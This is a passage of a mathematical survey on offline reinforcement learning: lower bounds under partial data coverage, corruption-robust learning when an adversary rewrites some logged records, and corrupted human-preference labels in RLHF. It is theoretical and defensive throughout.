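A log of complete episodes would make the first construction trivial, because the learner could follow each episode from the risky action to its outcome. Foster and colleagues left open whether complete episodes help in general. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) showed that complete episodes do not help in general with policy evaluation, which means estimating the return of a given policy. The researchers constructed problems with two actions, a small realizable class and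 complete episodes from a single behaviour policy. In these problems, the coverage ratio grows only polynomially with the horizon H, but the number of episodes needed grows exponentially.

This data is more natural than the data in the second theorem of Foster and colleagues, which came only from the first two steps of an episode. But the result does not by itself settle whether a learner can find a good policy, since a learner can sometimes choose well without being able to estimate returns.

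Jia and colleagues also show that the coverage ratio in a simplified environment determines the difficulty. When no function in the class distinguishes two states, and each state appears at most once in the data, the learner can do no better than treat them as a single state. The simplified environment merges all such states, and its transition probabilities are averages weighted by the data. The number of records needed for an accuracy of ε is at least of the order of its coverage ratio divided by ε.

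In the first construction of Foster and colleagues, for example, merging the intermediate states makes the risky action appear to lead to Z with probability 3/8. The log has no records from Z, so the merged ratio is infinite even though the original ratio is 16. In one of the examples of Jia and colleagues, the original ratio is of order H³, but the merged ratio grows exponentially with H.

### Four environments that share a value function for the hidden states

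These results do not assume Bellman completeness. Completeness and realizability are enough for learning when the data have full coverage, but that is a strong assumption, and practical methods aim to work when the data cover only the best policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that completeness and realizability are not enough in that case.

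An episode in their construction starts with a choice between actions u and v. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2, and the other with probability 1/2 + Δ. The better-paying action leads to a random state in a group B, and the other to a random state in a group A. Each group has m states, and nothing about a state shows which group it belongs to. From there the learner moves to a final state, also called A or B, and chooses between x, y and z, with these payments:

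| Final state | z | One of x and y | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The action that gives a reward of −2 is the same in both final states. There are four types of environment, depending on whether u or v leads to B and whether x or y gives that reward. Within each type, the hidden states can be split into two equal groups in any way.

The behaviour policy is sensible, choosing u and v equally often and always choosing z at the end. The best policy takes the first action with the higher reward and then z in state B, for a return of 3/2 + Δ. The data cover this policy, with C* at most 2.

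The function class has only four members, each pairing one of two first-step functions with one of two last-step functions. Every hidden state has a value of 1 because the best final action gives a reward of 1 in both A and B, so the class is realizable. It is also Bellman complete, because applying the Bellman update to either last-step function gives 1 for every hidden state, and updating that result gives one of the two first-step functions.

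The log contains no record of x or y, and guessing between them in state A gives an average reward of −1/2, so the learner should choose z in both final states. Since z gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A, the learner's reward depends on finding the first action that leads to B.

The learner could compare the first rewards, but detecting a difference of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. It could also look for a hidden state that appears both in a record of u or v and in a record that shows its final state. This takes on the order of √m records, as in the birthday problem. The value function does not help, because it is the same for every hidden state.

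A learner that has to guess loses 1/2 + Δ/2 on average. With 100 million states in each group, Δ = 0.001, and 1,000 records from each of the three steps, the proof gives an expected gap of at least 0.40, where the best return is about 1.5.

To make the bound depend on the target accuracy, Liu and colleagues add an earlier state from which only a fraction 4ε of episodes enter the hard part, while the rest earn nothing. The number of records needed is then at least a constant times

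(1/ε) × the smaller of √S and 1/Δ².

In an ordinary bandit, a learner that cannot detect a difference of Δ loses only Δ by choosing wrongly. Here it loses about 1/2, because the first action also determines whether it reaches a state where its only safe action earns a reward. States A and B have the same value under the value function, which is correct for someone who knows which of x and y is good. The learner doesn't know this, so A is much worse for it.

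Complete episodes would reveal the answer at once in this version. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues use a device from Jia and colleagues and put many layers of hidden states between the first and last decisions. In each layer, one action keeps the learner in its group, and another costs 2 and moves it to a random state from both groups. The behaviour policy chooses between them by coin toss. With a horizon of 24, only about one episode in a million avoids every random move, and in all the others the final state reveals nothing about the first action. The best policy never makes a random move, so C* is still at most 4. The number of episodes needed is then of order

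(1/ε) × the smallest of 2ᴴ, √S and 1/Δ²,

divided by a polynomial in H.

### Estimating values and choosing a policy

The example shows that a learner can narrow down the value function to a few candidates and still have no good way to act. Liu and colleagues therefore bound the suboptimality gap by two separate terms:

gap ≤ decision complexity + λ × estimation error,

where λ is a positive number that the learner chooses.

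The estimation error measures how badly the remaining candidates can violate the true Bellman equation along the best policy's path. Under suitable conditions, it shrinks in proportion to C*/n, where n is the number of records.

The decision complexity is the opponent's score in a game where both players play as well as possible. The learner chooses a policy, possibly a random mixture of several. The opponent then chooses an environment whose optimal Q-function is still among the candidates. The opponent's score is the learner's gap in that environment, minus λ times the largest conflict between the environment and any candidate, measured along that environment's best policy. The decision complexity is low if some policy does reasonably well in every environment that remains plausible.

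This game also shows a weakness in a common form of pessimism. Suppose the learner makes a single choice between x and y, and two candidates remain. Under the first, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. Under the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. Some methods select the candidate whose best action has the lowest value, which is the second, and therefore choose y. If the first candidate is true, they lose 1. A learner that compares the worst case of each action would choose x and lose at most 0.02.

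Methods based on the optimal Q-function often use the riskier rule because a candidate function gives the value of only its own best policy. The method of Liu and colleagues avoids this by considering all the environments that the candidates could describe. As stated, it must search over all policies and all such environments, so it is more useful for proofs than as a practical algorithm. Even this method cannot help in the construction with actions u and v, because every policy does badly in at least one plausible environment.

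### Conditions that restore learning

Liu and colleagues compare their lower bound with earlier results. In this table, "learnable" means the number of records needed does not depend on the number of states.

| What the data cover | What the function class satisfies | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible next state, in proportion to its probability | Contains the optimal Q-function | Yes |
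| All policies | Contains the Q-function of every policy | No |
| All policies | Contains the optimal Q-function and is complete | Yes |
| The best policy | Contains the Q-function of every policy and is complete for each | Yes |
| The best policy | Contains the optimal Q-function, is complete and is linear | Yes |
| The best policy | Contains the optimal Q-function and is complete | No |

The coverage condition in the first row is stronger than covering all policies. If taking an action in one state leads to another state with some probability, the second state's share of the data must not be much smaller than that probability. The first construction of Foster and colleagues violates this condition because unplanted states often lead to Z, and the data contains no records from Z.

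For the last row, Liu and colleagues identify three conditions that limit the decision complexity. One is a value gap, meaning that the best action in every state beats all others by at least Δ. The decision complexity is then at most H²/(2λΔ²), plus λ times the estimation error. With the best choice of λ, the number of records needed grows in proportion to 1/(Δ²ε²). The lower bound has the same dependence on Δ, but 1/ε in place of 1/ε². A value gap can determine whether learning is possible at all in this setting, whereas it only made learning faster in the linear problems that Nguyen-Tang and colleagues studied.

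A value gap helps only if the aim is to match the best policy. Suppose u gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and v with probability 0.5, whichever of them leads to B. The learner soon finds out which action has the higher expected reward, but not which leads to B. The log covers a policy that goes to B and chooses z, with a return of at least 1.5, but the learner cannot reliably find it. Pessimistic learners in small state spaces can match any policy that the data cover, but that guarantee does not extend to this setting.

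When actions vary continuously, as drug doses do, there is no gap in value between the best action and the rest, because a slightly different dose is almost as good as the best one. Liu and colleagues show that a curvature condition can replace the gap in linear models. Under this condition, an action's value must be lower than the best action's by at least a fixed power of the distance between their features.

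The remaining condition for the decision complexity is regularisation, which adds to the objective a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The number of records then grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work. The two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier one measured the gap in ordinary return and the new one includes the penalty in the return. The constants are also very large. If the penalty is 0.1 times the KL divergence and H is 10, the bound multiplies the square root of the estimation error by about 12 million, so it guarantees a gap below 1 only with more than 100 trillion records.

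The learner also needs a condition that controls the estimation error, such as Bellman completeness or weight realizability. Weight realizability requires a second function class that contains the occupancy ratio whose largest value is C*. Any condition for the decision complexity can be combined with any condition for the estimation error. Earlier papers had studied weight realizability together with a value gap or with regularisation.

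The third option for the estimation error is low Bellman rank, meaning a candidate's average error under a policy is the inner product of two low-dimensional vectors, one for the policy and one for the candidate. This condition is standard in online learning but not enough for ordinary offline data. The collector must also draw policies at random and supply two independent records from each, and the policies' vectors must cover the best policy's vector. Liu and colleagues prove that dropping either requirement can again make the number of records grow faster than any polynomial.

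## What a small corrupted fraction of the data costs

An adversary who rewrites a few well-chosen records can do as much harm as sparse data or data from the wrong environment. Suppose the clinic has records of 10,000 first visits, that 100 of these patients took the antibiotic, and that 80 of the 100 were recovering by the second visit. The painkiller looks like the better first choice once the antibiotic's recovery rate drops below 43.3%, so the adversary only has to change 37 of the 80 recoveries to failures, which is 0.37% of the log. If half of the patients had taken the antibiotic and recovered at the same 80% rate, the adversary would have to change more than 18% of the log.

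### The contamination model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) formally defined this kind of corruption in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. An adversary reads all N records in a clean log and replaces any ηN of them with whatever it likes, including actions that nobody took and rewards of any size. The learner receives the altered log with no sign of which records are false.

Random perturbations tend to cancel out over many sources, but an adversary's changes can all push in the same direction.

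### The pigeonhole argument

Zhang and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a suboptimality gap below order dHη, where d is the number of features in a linear model. In a small state space, each state-action pair has its own feature, so d = SA.

Suppose a log of 100,000 records covers SA = 100 state-action pairs, with a horizon of 10. At least one pair has 1,000 records or fewer. With η = 0.001, the adversary can change 100 records. If it changes only records of this rare pair, it alters at least a tenth of the evidence about the pair. In general, it can alter at least a share SAη of the rarest pair's records.

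The proof compares two environments. In environment A, one familiar pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05, and no other pair gives a reward. Environment B is the same, except that the rare pair also gives a reward of 1, with probability 0.1. In both, a policy can go to either pair and repeat it until the episode ends.

A clean log from B contains about 100 rewards from the rare pair. The adversary sets them all to 0, which lowers the pair's mean reward from 0.1 to 0 and makes the log look like a clean one from A. If the learner treats the log as clean and chooses the familiar pair, it loses 0.05 per step in B, or 0.5 over ten steps. If it treats the log as corrupted and chooses the rare pair, it loses the same 0.5 in A, where that pair gives no reward. In general, the loss is SAHη/2.

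The formal bound has a smaller constant because a learner that chooses between the two pairs by coin toss loses only half as much in each environment. The learner also needs a few steps to move down the tree of states used in the proof. With ten states and ten actions, the tree has three levels, and the bound of Zhang and colleagues is (10 − 3) × 0.1/4 = 0.175. The bound holds with probability at least 1/4, because the rare pair sometimes produces more rewards than the adversary can erase.

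The data collector cannot avoid this problem by choosing a better behaviour policy in advance. The best policy records all state-action pairs equally often, which gives each pair a share of exactly 1/(SA). A less even log is more vulnerable, because if the rare pair had only 100 of the 100,000 records, the adversary could rewrite all of them. Even with equal shares, the adversary can rewrite every record of a pair once the number of pairs reaches 1/η, so corrupting 0.1% of the data can make learning hopeless in a problem with 1,000 pairs.

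### What the adversary does not need

The adversary in this proof changes only rewards. False transitions could do more damage, since a false next state can shift a value estimate by up to H, while changing one reward within the range 0 to 1 shifts it by at most 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that the argument still works if the adversary cannot read the log and knows only how often each state-action pair tends to appear.

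More data does not help, because the number of records the adversary can change grows in proportion to the log. With 10 million records, the rare pair would have 100,000 and the adversary could change 10,000, still a tenth of the pair's records. For clean data from a single environment, the lower bound on the gap shrinks to zero as the log grows, but here it stays at the order of dHη. It would shrink only if the number of false records grew more slowly than the log.

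This result differs from the one for estimating the mean of a d-dimensional distribution from corrupted data, where robust methods can achieve an error that does not grow with d. In that problem, every record gives information about the same mean, so the adversary controls only a fraction η of the evidence. An offline learner has to estimate a separate mean reward for each of the SA state-action pairs, and each record gives information about only one of them.

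Robust regression has a similar advantage, because analysts usually measure its error as an average over the data. An error of 0.1 on a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the log adds only 0.001 to the average. But the learned policy may choose that pair at every step, in which case the full error affects its return each time.

### Robust value iteration

The lower bound does not rule out methods that limit the damage to roughly this level. The usual method for linear models works backwards from the last step and fits its value estimates by least squares. A single false reward of a million can ruin a least-squares fit. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace least squares with robust regression, which limits the influence of any small group of records.

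Zhang and colleagues' method splits the log at random into H parts, one for each step. At each step, it uses robust regression on the features φ(s, a) to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It then subtracts a penalty if coverage is incomplete and clips the result to the possible range, from 0 to the number of steps left. The split makes the value estimates independent of the records used to fit the current step, which tightens the proof. Zhang and colleagues say that practical versions do not need the split.

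Suppose first that the data have uniform coverage, so that the average of φφᵀ is at least cI. The method then needs no penalty, and with enough data its gap is at most of order

(σ + H)H²η/c,

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. If feature vectors have length at most 1, c cannot exceed 1/d. The bound is therefore of order dH³η at best. It matches the lower bound in d and η but is larger by a factor of H².

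That factor matters in the example with 100 pairs. If all pairs are equally common, c is 0.01, and with σ = 0.5 and η = 0.001 the formula gives 105 before constants, although no policy can earn more than 10. The guarantee is informative only when η is below about 0.0001. The lower bound for η = 0.001 is a few tenths, so the true loss from corruption could be anywhere between the two bounds.

### Why weaker coverage gives a square root

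If the data cover only one good policy, Zhang and colleagues measure coverage with the relative condition number. This is the largest ratio, over all feature directions, of the variation under that policy to the variation in the data. In a small state space it equals C*, apart from averaging over the steps, so we can keep that name. With enough data, the gap to the covered policy is then at most of order

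H²d√(C*η).

They head this part of their paper "without coverage", but the guarantee still requires C* to be finite.

The square root comes from the guarantee for robust regression, which bounds only the average squared error over the log. Leaving aside the scale of the noise, that bound is on the order of η. A pair with a share p of the log could account for all of that error, so its squared error could be as large as η/p and its error as large as √(η/p). For the rare pair in the example, this is √0.1, or about 0.32, but the adversary can shift that pair's mean reward by only η/p = 0.1. The penalty has to allow for 0.32, so it is about three times as large as necessary, and that ratio grows as η gets smaller.

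In a small state space, the learner could simply use a penalty proportional to η/p. Its counterpart for linear models is the first of these two, and Zhang and colleagues use one of the second form:

Hη√(φᵀΛ⁻²φ)  and  H√η × √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where Λ is the average of φφᵀ in the data plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. They compared the two in a simulation with three features, a million records and η = 0.01. When the data varied well in every direction, the penalty proportional to η was close to the largest error an adversary could cause. As the variation in one direction shrank, that penalty grew rapidly, while the one with √η stayed bounded, as did the true worst-case error. Neither was tight throughout, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a better penalty could make the gap proportional to η. Both penalties also depend on η, so the learner has to know it or a good upper limit.

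### Giving uncertain records less weight

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, obtained an error proportional to the amount of corruption for a wider range of function classes. They measured corruption by adding up how much each change shifts the Bellman update, a total called the cumulative corruption ζ, rather than by counting false records. A thousand changes that each shift the update by 0.01 therefore count the same as ten that each shift it by 1.

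Their adversary also acts while the data are being collected. It sees each state and action, then changes the reward or the next state before the collector observes them. A false next state can therefore change the rest of the episode. The later records count toward ζ only if they misstate what happens from the states they contain. Unlike the adversary in Zhang and colleagues, this one cannot invent records of actions that nobody took.

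With ordinary least squares, corruption can add an amount of order ζ to the total squared error over the log. Taking the root then gives an error that grows with √ζ, much as in the argument above. Ye and colleagues avoid this by dividing each record's squared error by

max(1, u/α),

where α is a tuning constant and u is the record's uncertainty. To find u, they take two functions in the class and divide their disagreement at this record by the square root of their total weighted squared disagreement over the log, plus a small constant. The uncertainty is the largest such ratio for any two functions. A record has a high uncertainty if the other records say little about its value, and these are the records where an adversary can do most harm.

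The uncertainties and weights depend on each other, so the method starts with equal weights and recalculates until no divisor more than doubles in a round.

In a small state space, a state-action pair with m records keeps full weight if m is at least 1/α². Otherwise, each of its records gets a weight of α²m. With α = 0.05, a pair needs 400 records for full weight, and a pair with 100 records counts as if it had 25. The lower weights make the pair's penalty proportional to 1/(αm) instead of 1/√m, which is larger, but they leave its average reward unchanged because all of its records have the same weight. Ye and colleagues set α in inverse proportion to ζ, so the penalty on rare pairs scales as ζ/m, which is how far a total corruption of ζ can shift an average of m values. In larger function classes, the weights also change the fit, because one record can affect predictions for other pairs.

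For a linear model and n episodes, with returns scaled to at most 1, the corruption adds an error of order dζ/n. If ζ is at most √n, the gap still shrinks at the same rate. With 10,000 episodes, for example, that allows a total corruption of about 100. If the adversary corrupts a fixed fraction of the records, ζ grows in proportion to n and the error never disappears, which agrees with the bound of Zhang and colleagues. Ye and colleagues adapt that bound to their own measure and show that the dependence on ζ, d and n is the best possible, even for a learner that knows ζ.

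### Different names for coverage

The rate of dζ/n needs a stronger assumption than the single-policy coverage described in this paper's abstract. The general bound is proportional to ζQ/n, where Q is a coverage coefficient for the best policy. Q includes the weights, which depend on ζ, so in general Q does too. To replace Q with d, Ye and colleagues assume a "well-explored dataset", which means that any two functions that differ somewhere must also differ noticeably on average over the data. For linear models, this is uniform coverage. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) lists the result under uniform coverage in a later comparison.

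In a small state space, however, each pair's weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Q and cancels, so Q is at most S times C*. The error is therefore proportional to the corruption even if the data cover only the best policy, and the square root in Zhang and colleagues' result arises only in larger problems.

### Corrupted transitions

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the weights to model-based learning, which estimates the transition probabilities. The learner knows the rewards, and the adversary changes only the transitions, again during data collection. The adversary can make a possible next state more or less likely but cannot send the learner to an impossible one.

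The method fits a transition model by weighted maximum likelihood and keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the fitted one. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over these models. It assumes that the class of models contains the true one and that no model's probabilities differ from the true ones by more than a fixed factor. Unlike the 2023 method, it does not need Bellman completeness.

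Suppose that, at each step, the relative changes to the transition probabilities sum to at most Z over n episodes. Under uniform coverage with constant c, corruption adds at most order ZH/(nc) to the gap. On some problem, every learner has a gap of at least order Z/(nc). The researchers suggest that the missing factor of H may be hidden in c, which scales as 1/H in their hard instance. They also give a bound without assuming uniform coverage, but it contains a weighted coefficient like Q.

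Zhang and colleagues contrasted offline learning with online learning, for which the best lower bound under corruption in 2021 was of order Hη, without the factor d. The 2024 paper proves that an online learner can lose at least (H − 2)(d − 1)Z/64 in total over a long enough run. The adversary sees each action before it interferes, so it can save its budget for the actions that matter. Collecting new data therefore does not remove the dimension factor if the adversary can corrupt that data too.

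### More features than records

A bound that grows with the number of features d is useless if there are more features than records. Tran and colleagues study this case. They assume that only a small number s of the features affect rewards or transitions, and that the learner does not know which ones. The adversary can replace a fraction η of whole episodes.

Robust value iteration needs a penalty that protects each state-action pair separately, and here a different set of s features could be the worst case for each pair. Tran and colleagues show that, even with clean data, penalties set this way can become so large that the guarantee is meaningless. They instead use an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and can build in caution without a separate penalty for every pair.

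If the data cover the best policy, the gap on clean data is at most of order H²√(sC*)/N^(1/4), where C* is computed only over directions that involve at most 2s features. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in most of the earlier results, but the bound depends on the number of features only through logarithms. Corruption adds an error of order H³√(sC*η). C* can still be large, so a policy that relies on a rarely recorded action remains vulnerable.

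This rate depends on a regression method that takes too long to run on large problems. The method's average squared error is of order η, while the fast alternative's is of order √η. By the same reasoning, the gap with the fast method would grow as η^(1/4). For η = 0.0001, this term would be 0.1 instead of 0.01, before the other factors are included.

Under uniform coverage, the sparse method's error is of order H³s√η/c, a worse dependence on η than Zhang and colleagues obtain. Tran and colleagues suspect that their regression guarantee is far from optimal, and a better one would directly improve the result. The constant c is also scaled differently in the two papers. Zhang and colleagues limit the length of the whole feature vector, which forces c below 1/d, while Tran and colleagues limit each feature separately, so c need not shrink as features are added.

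### Corrupted human preferences

Some logs record people's preferences instead of rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models, people say which of two episodes or answers is better. The learner usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the first one's total reward minus the second's. The learner estimates a reward function from the comparisons and then looks for a good policy.

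*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an adversary who can change both the labels and the episodes in a fraction η of the comparisons. The method alternates between choosing the 1 − η share of the comparisons that the current reward function explains best and refitting the reward function to that share. It then passes the estimated rewards to a corruption-robust offline learner, such as that of Zhang and colleagues. The result depends on the coverage condition. The middle column of this table shows what each condition would mean for ordinary records of a single decision.

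| Coverage condition | Meaning for a single decision | Growth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | Every action has at least a fixed share of the records | Nearly η |
| Relative condition number | C* is finite | η^(1/4) |
| Relative condition number and generalised coverage ratio | The squares of the ratios in C* also have a finite sum | √η |

"Nearly η" stands for η × exp(√log(1/η)). At η = 0.001, the extra factor is about 14.

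The rate of η^(1/4) arises because the learner has to be cautious about the reward function as well as the policy. It searches the plausible reward functions for the least favourable one, which requires the slope of the best return with respect to the rewards. The method of Zhang and colleagues estimates only the return itself, with an error of order √η, and calculating a slope from these inexact values magnifies the error. Mandal and colleagues recover the √η rate with a new robust learner that estimates the slope directly.

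When coverage is poor, the bound with the better rate can be the larger of the two. Suppose C* is 10 because the best action has a tenth of the records. The sum of squares is then 100. Ignoring all other factors, the two bounds are 100√η and (10η)^(1/4), and the first is smaller only if η is below one in ten million.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extended this work to several agents with different preferences. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The data must cover more than the equilibrium, because the learner also has to estimate what each agent would get by deviating from it. If the data cover the equilibrium and all such deviations, the error grows as √η, and under uniform coverage it is again nearly proportional to η.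 Finding a Nash equilibrium can take impractically long, but the paper also gives a faster method with the same √η rate for a weaker kind of equilibrium.

In other papers, the adversary can change only the labels. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, analyse both the usual approach and direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For linear models, they reduce both to estimating the parameters of a logistic regression. They also judge the guarantees in the 2024 version of the paper by Mandal and colleagues to be either suboptimal or not fully proved. The rates in the table come from a text dated July 2026.

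Zhou and colleagues found that an adversary's changes do more harm when made after a privacy mechanism randomly flips some labels than when made before. Suppose the mechanism flips each label with probability 1/4, which halves the average difference between the two answers. The learner compensates by doubling the observed difference. If the adversary acts after the mechanism, this also doubles the effect of the adversary's changes. If the adversary acts before, the mechanism halves that effect and the doubling restores it to its original size.

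Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove an error bound proportional to η when the data cover only the best policy. An earlier analysis of the same algorithm gave √η. The new result does not settle the question Zhang and colleagues left open, because it assumes a weaker adversary. Each label has an independent chance η of coming from a bad distribution, so the adversary cannot choose which labels to corrupt. In the example with 100 pairs, this adversary would alter about one of the rare pair's 1,000 records, while one that could choose would alter 100 of them.

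## Why a learner cannot tell clean data from corrupted data

Most of these robust methods take the corrupted fraction η, or a similar measure of corruption, as an input. Zhang and colleagues prove that estimating η from the log instead cannot work in general when the log contains few records of some actions. If a learner's error vanishes on clean data, its error will be large on some corrupted log.

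### One log with two explanations

Suppose a bandit log has 1,000 records, and every reward is 0 or 1. Arm 1 has 200 records with an average reward of 0.75, and arm 2 has 800 with an average of 0.5. The learner knows that an adversary may have altered 10% of the records, but not whether there was an adversary.

If the log is clean, arm 1 is better by about 0.25. But the same log could also come from a bandit where arm 1 gives a reward of 1 only a quarter of the time and arm 2 is better by 0.25. Arm 1's clean records would then contain 50 ones and 150 zeros, and an adversary who changed 100 of the zeros to ones would produce the average of 0.75.

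The two logs are identical, so no statistical test can tell the two explanations apart. By the two-environment argument, every learner has an expected loss of at least 0.125 under one of the explanations, however long the log is.

A learner whose error vanishes on clean data must choose arm 1 almost always once the log is long enough, so it loses nearly the full 0.25 if the other explanation is true. The lower-confidence-bound rule, the ordinary form of pessimism, also chooses arm 1. With a permitted error probability of 1/1000, it scores arm 1 at 0.61 and arm 2 at 0.43. Its penalty accounts for chance variation, which averages out as records accumulate, but not for false records.

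### How the loss reaches one half

In the general version, arm 1 has a share p of the log. Its true mean is 1/2 + η/(2p) if the log is clean and 1/2 − η/(2p) if it is not, and arm 2's mean is always 1/2. The wrong choice therefore costs η/(2p). For η = 0.1, this gives:

| Arm 1's share of the log | Share of arm 1's records the adversary can alter | Arm 1's mean, clean log | Arm 1's mean, corrupted log | Loss from the wrong choice |
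|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The adversary can make 100 changes in every row. A behaviour policy that rarely tries arm 1 creates the weakness, because those changes can then affect a larger share of the evidence about that arm.

The theorem uses the case in the last row, where p = η. For every η up to 1/2 and every learner whose suboptimality gap vanishes on clean data, some bandit and adversary make the gap at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4. The probability is below 1 because arm 1 sometimes has more records than the adversary can alter.

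Unlike the dHη bound, this loss does not shrink with η. If η is 0.001, an arm that makes up 0.1% of the log causes the same loss of 1/2. The loss can also be larger. If arm 2 had a mean reward of 0.9 and every record of arm 1 had a reward of 1, the learner would still have to choose arm 1, and would lose 0.9 if the adversary had written those records.

Good coverage of the best arm does not prevent this. In the corrupted case of the last row, arm 2 is best and makes up 90% of the log, so C* is only about 1.1, compared with 10 in the clean case. A learner that knew C* could tell the two cases apart, but the theorem assumes that it does not. An analyst who is confident that a clinic's doctors usually chose the better drug has a reason to prefer arm 2, but copying the doctors would lead to the same choice.

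### Estimates can adapt but confidence intervals cannot

Results in robust statistics seem to contradict this theorem. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general way to convert estimators that need a tight bound on η into ones that need no bound and are essentially as accurate. In one experiment in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025), the true corruption was 20%, and most estimators did almost equally well with the assumed level set anywhere from 1% to 46%.

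A pessimistic learner, however, needs to know how wrong each estimate could be. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, study this problem for the mean of a normal distribution, where each of n records has a chance η of coming from an arbitrary other distribution. The sample median has an error of order 1/√n + η, and nobody needs η to calculate it. But a confidence interval that is valid for every η up to 5% must have a length of at least order

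1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/η)).

Even if the data happen to be clean, the first term remains. To halve it, a statistician with a million records would need 10²⁴.

For yes-or-no data, the interval may not shrink at all. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives the example of a sample with 10% ones. The true rate could be 10%, or it could be zero with 10% false records, so any valid interval is at least 0.1 long, however large the sample. If all the records are zeros, the true rate must be close to zero as long as η is below 1/2. An offline learner cannot rely on this for a rare arm, because an adversary who targets that arm may be able to alter more than half of its records.

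The difficulty remains even when the adversary is weaker. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) considers an adversary who can shift the means of some records but cannot change the measurement noise. If the noise level is also unknown, the confidence interval can shrink no faster than n^(−1/8), so making it ten times shorter takes at least 100 million times as much data. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) studies the same problem for means with many coordinates, where the difficulty again depends critically on whether the statistician knows η.

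These papers are not about reinforcement learning, but they help explain why pessimistic methods, which rely on lower confidence bounds, need η.

### Choosing the settings from the log

In practice, researchers often treat the corruption level as a setting to tune. The theory of Ye and colleagues requires the cumulative corruption ζ, but in their experiments they tune the constant α that controls the weights. They suggest a default of order 1/√n, borrowed from online learning. This default is designed for ζ up to about √n, and an adversary who corrupts a fixed fraction of a long log will exceed that limit. They leave open the case where the corruption level is unknown.

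The theorem also applies to automatic tuning, because a procedure that tries several settings and picks one using only the log is itself a learner. It therefore makes the same choice under both explanations.

Some selection rules would even favour policies trained as if the log were accurate. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which studies when to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, trains policies with many settings and selects among them by the average value each policy's own critic, or value estimator, gives at the end of training. On the two-arm log, a critic that treats the records as accurate would value arm 1 at 0.75. A critic that allows for corruption would give lower values, so this rule would choose the policy with the first critic even if the records were false.

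*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) fits a model of the environment to the log and tests each hyperparameter setting in that model. A model fitted to the two-arm log would also give arm 1 a reward of 0.75. The mistake would matter less in that paper, because the chosen agent keeps learning online and can discover that arm 1's reward is lower.

Researchers who tune a method in the real environment give it information that an offline learner would lack. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses earlier work on unreported online evaluations, which showed that each algorithm's performance changes with the number of evaluations allowed. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that even offline policy evaluation methods often have settings tuned online. It proposes TOReL, which tunes from the log alone. Tuning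 this way makes comparisons fairer, but TOReL would still face the ambiguity of the two-arm log.

### Why experiments help

An online learner can pull each arm 500 times. Suppose the adversary also alters 10% of these new records and makes all 100 changes to arm 1's records. This shifts arm 1's average by at most 0.2. Ignoring sampling error, the average stays above 0.5 if arm 1's true mean is 0.75 and below 0.5 if it is 0.25. The learner therefore finds the better arm without knowing whether there was an adversary.

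The adversary could still hide a difference smaller than 0.2, but then the wrong choice is worse by less than 0.2. Experimenting ensures that no arm has too few records, though it does not stop the corruption.

Rarely visited states are harder to reach in problems with many steps. Zhang and colleagues cite their own earlier online method, which has a gap of order √(κη) but needs a separate exploration policy. Here κ measures how well that policy covers the relevant states and actions. Without such a policy, the best result they cite, by Lykouris and colleagues, tolerates a corrupted fraction of only about 1/√T over T episodes, or 0.1% for a million episodes. Neither method requires knowing η.

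### A bound on the corrupted fraction

An offline learner needs information from outside the log, such as a limit on how many records are false. In the two-arm example, the adversary has to change more than 50 of arm 1's records to reverse the ranking, so a learner that knows fewer than 5% of the 1,000 records are false can conclude that arm 1 is better, barring chance variation in the data.

A learner that knows at most 10% of the log is corrupted still cannot tell whether the log is clean, but it can choose cautiously. Arm 1's true mean could be as low as 0.25 and arm 2's as low as 0.375, so a cautious learner picks arm 2. This choice is right if an adversary altered the log, but if the log is clean, it loses 0.25 in mean reward, however long the log is.

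The √(C*η) guarantee of Zhang and colleagues relies on a tight bound on η. In the two-arm example, C* is 1.25 if the log is corrupted and 5 if it is clean, so the guarantee is weaker on the clean log, where the cautious learner errs. With η = 0.001 and an arm with a 0.1% share, the bound protects the learner from the loss of 1/2 on the corrupted log, but the learner's error is no longer guaranteed to vanish on clean data. The methods of Tran and colleagues and of Nika and colleagues for data without uniform coverage also use η to set their level of caution.

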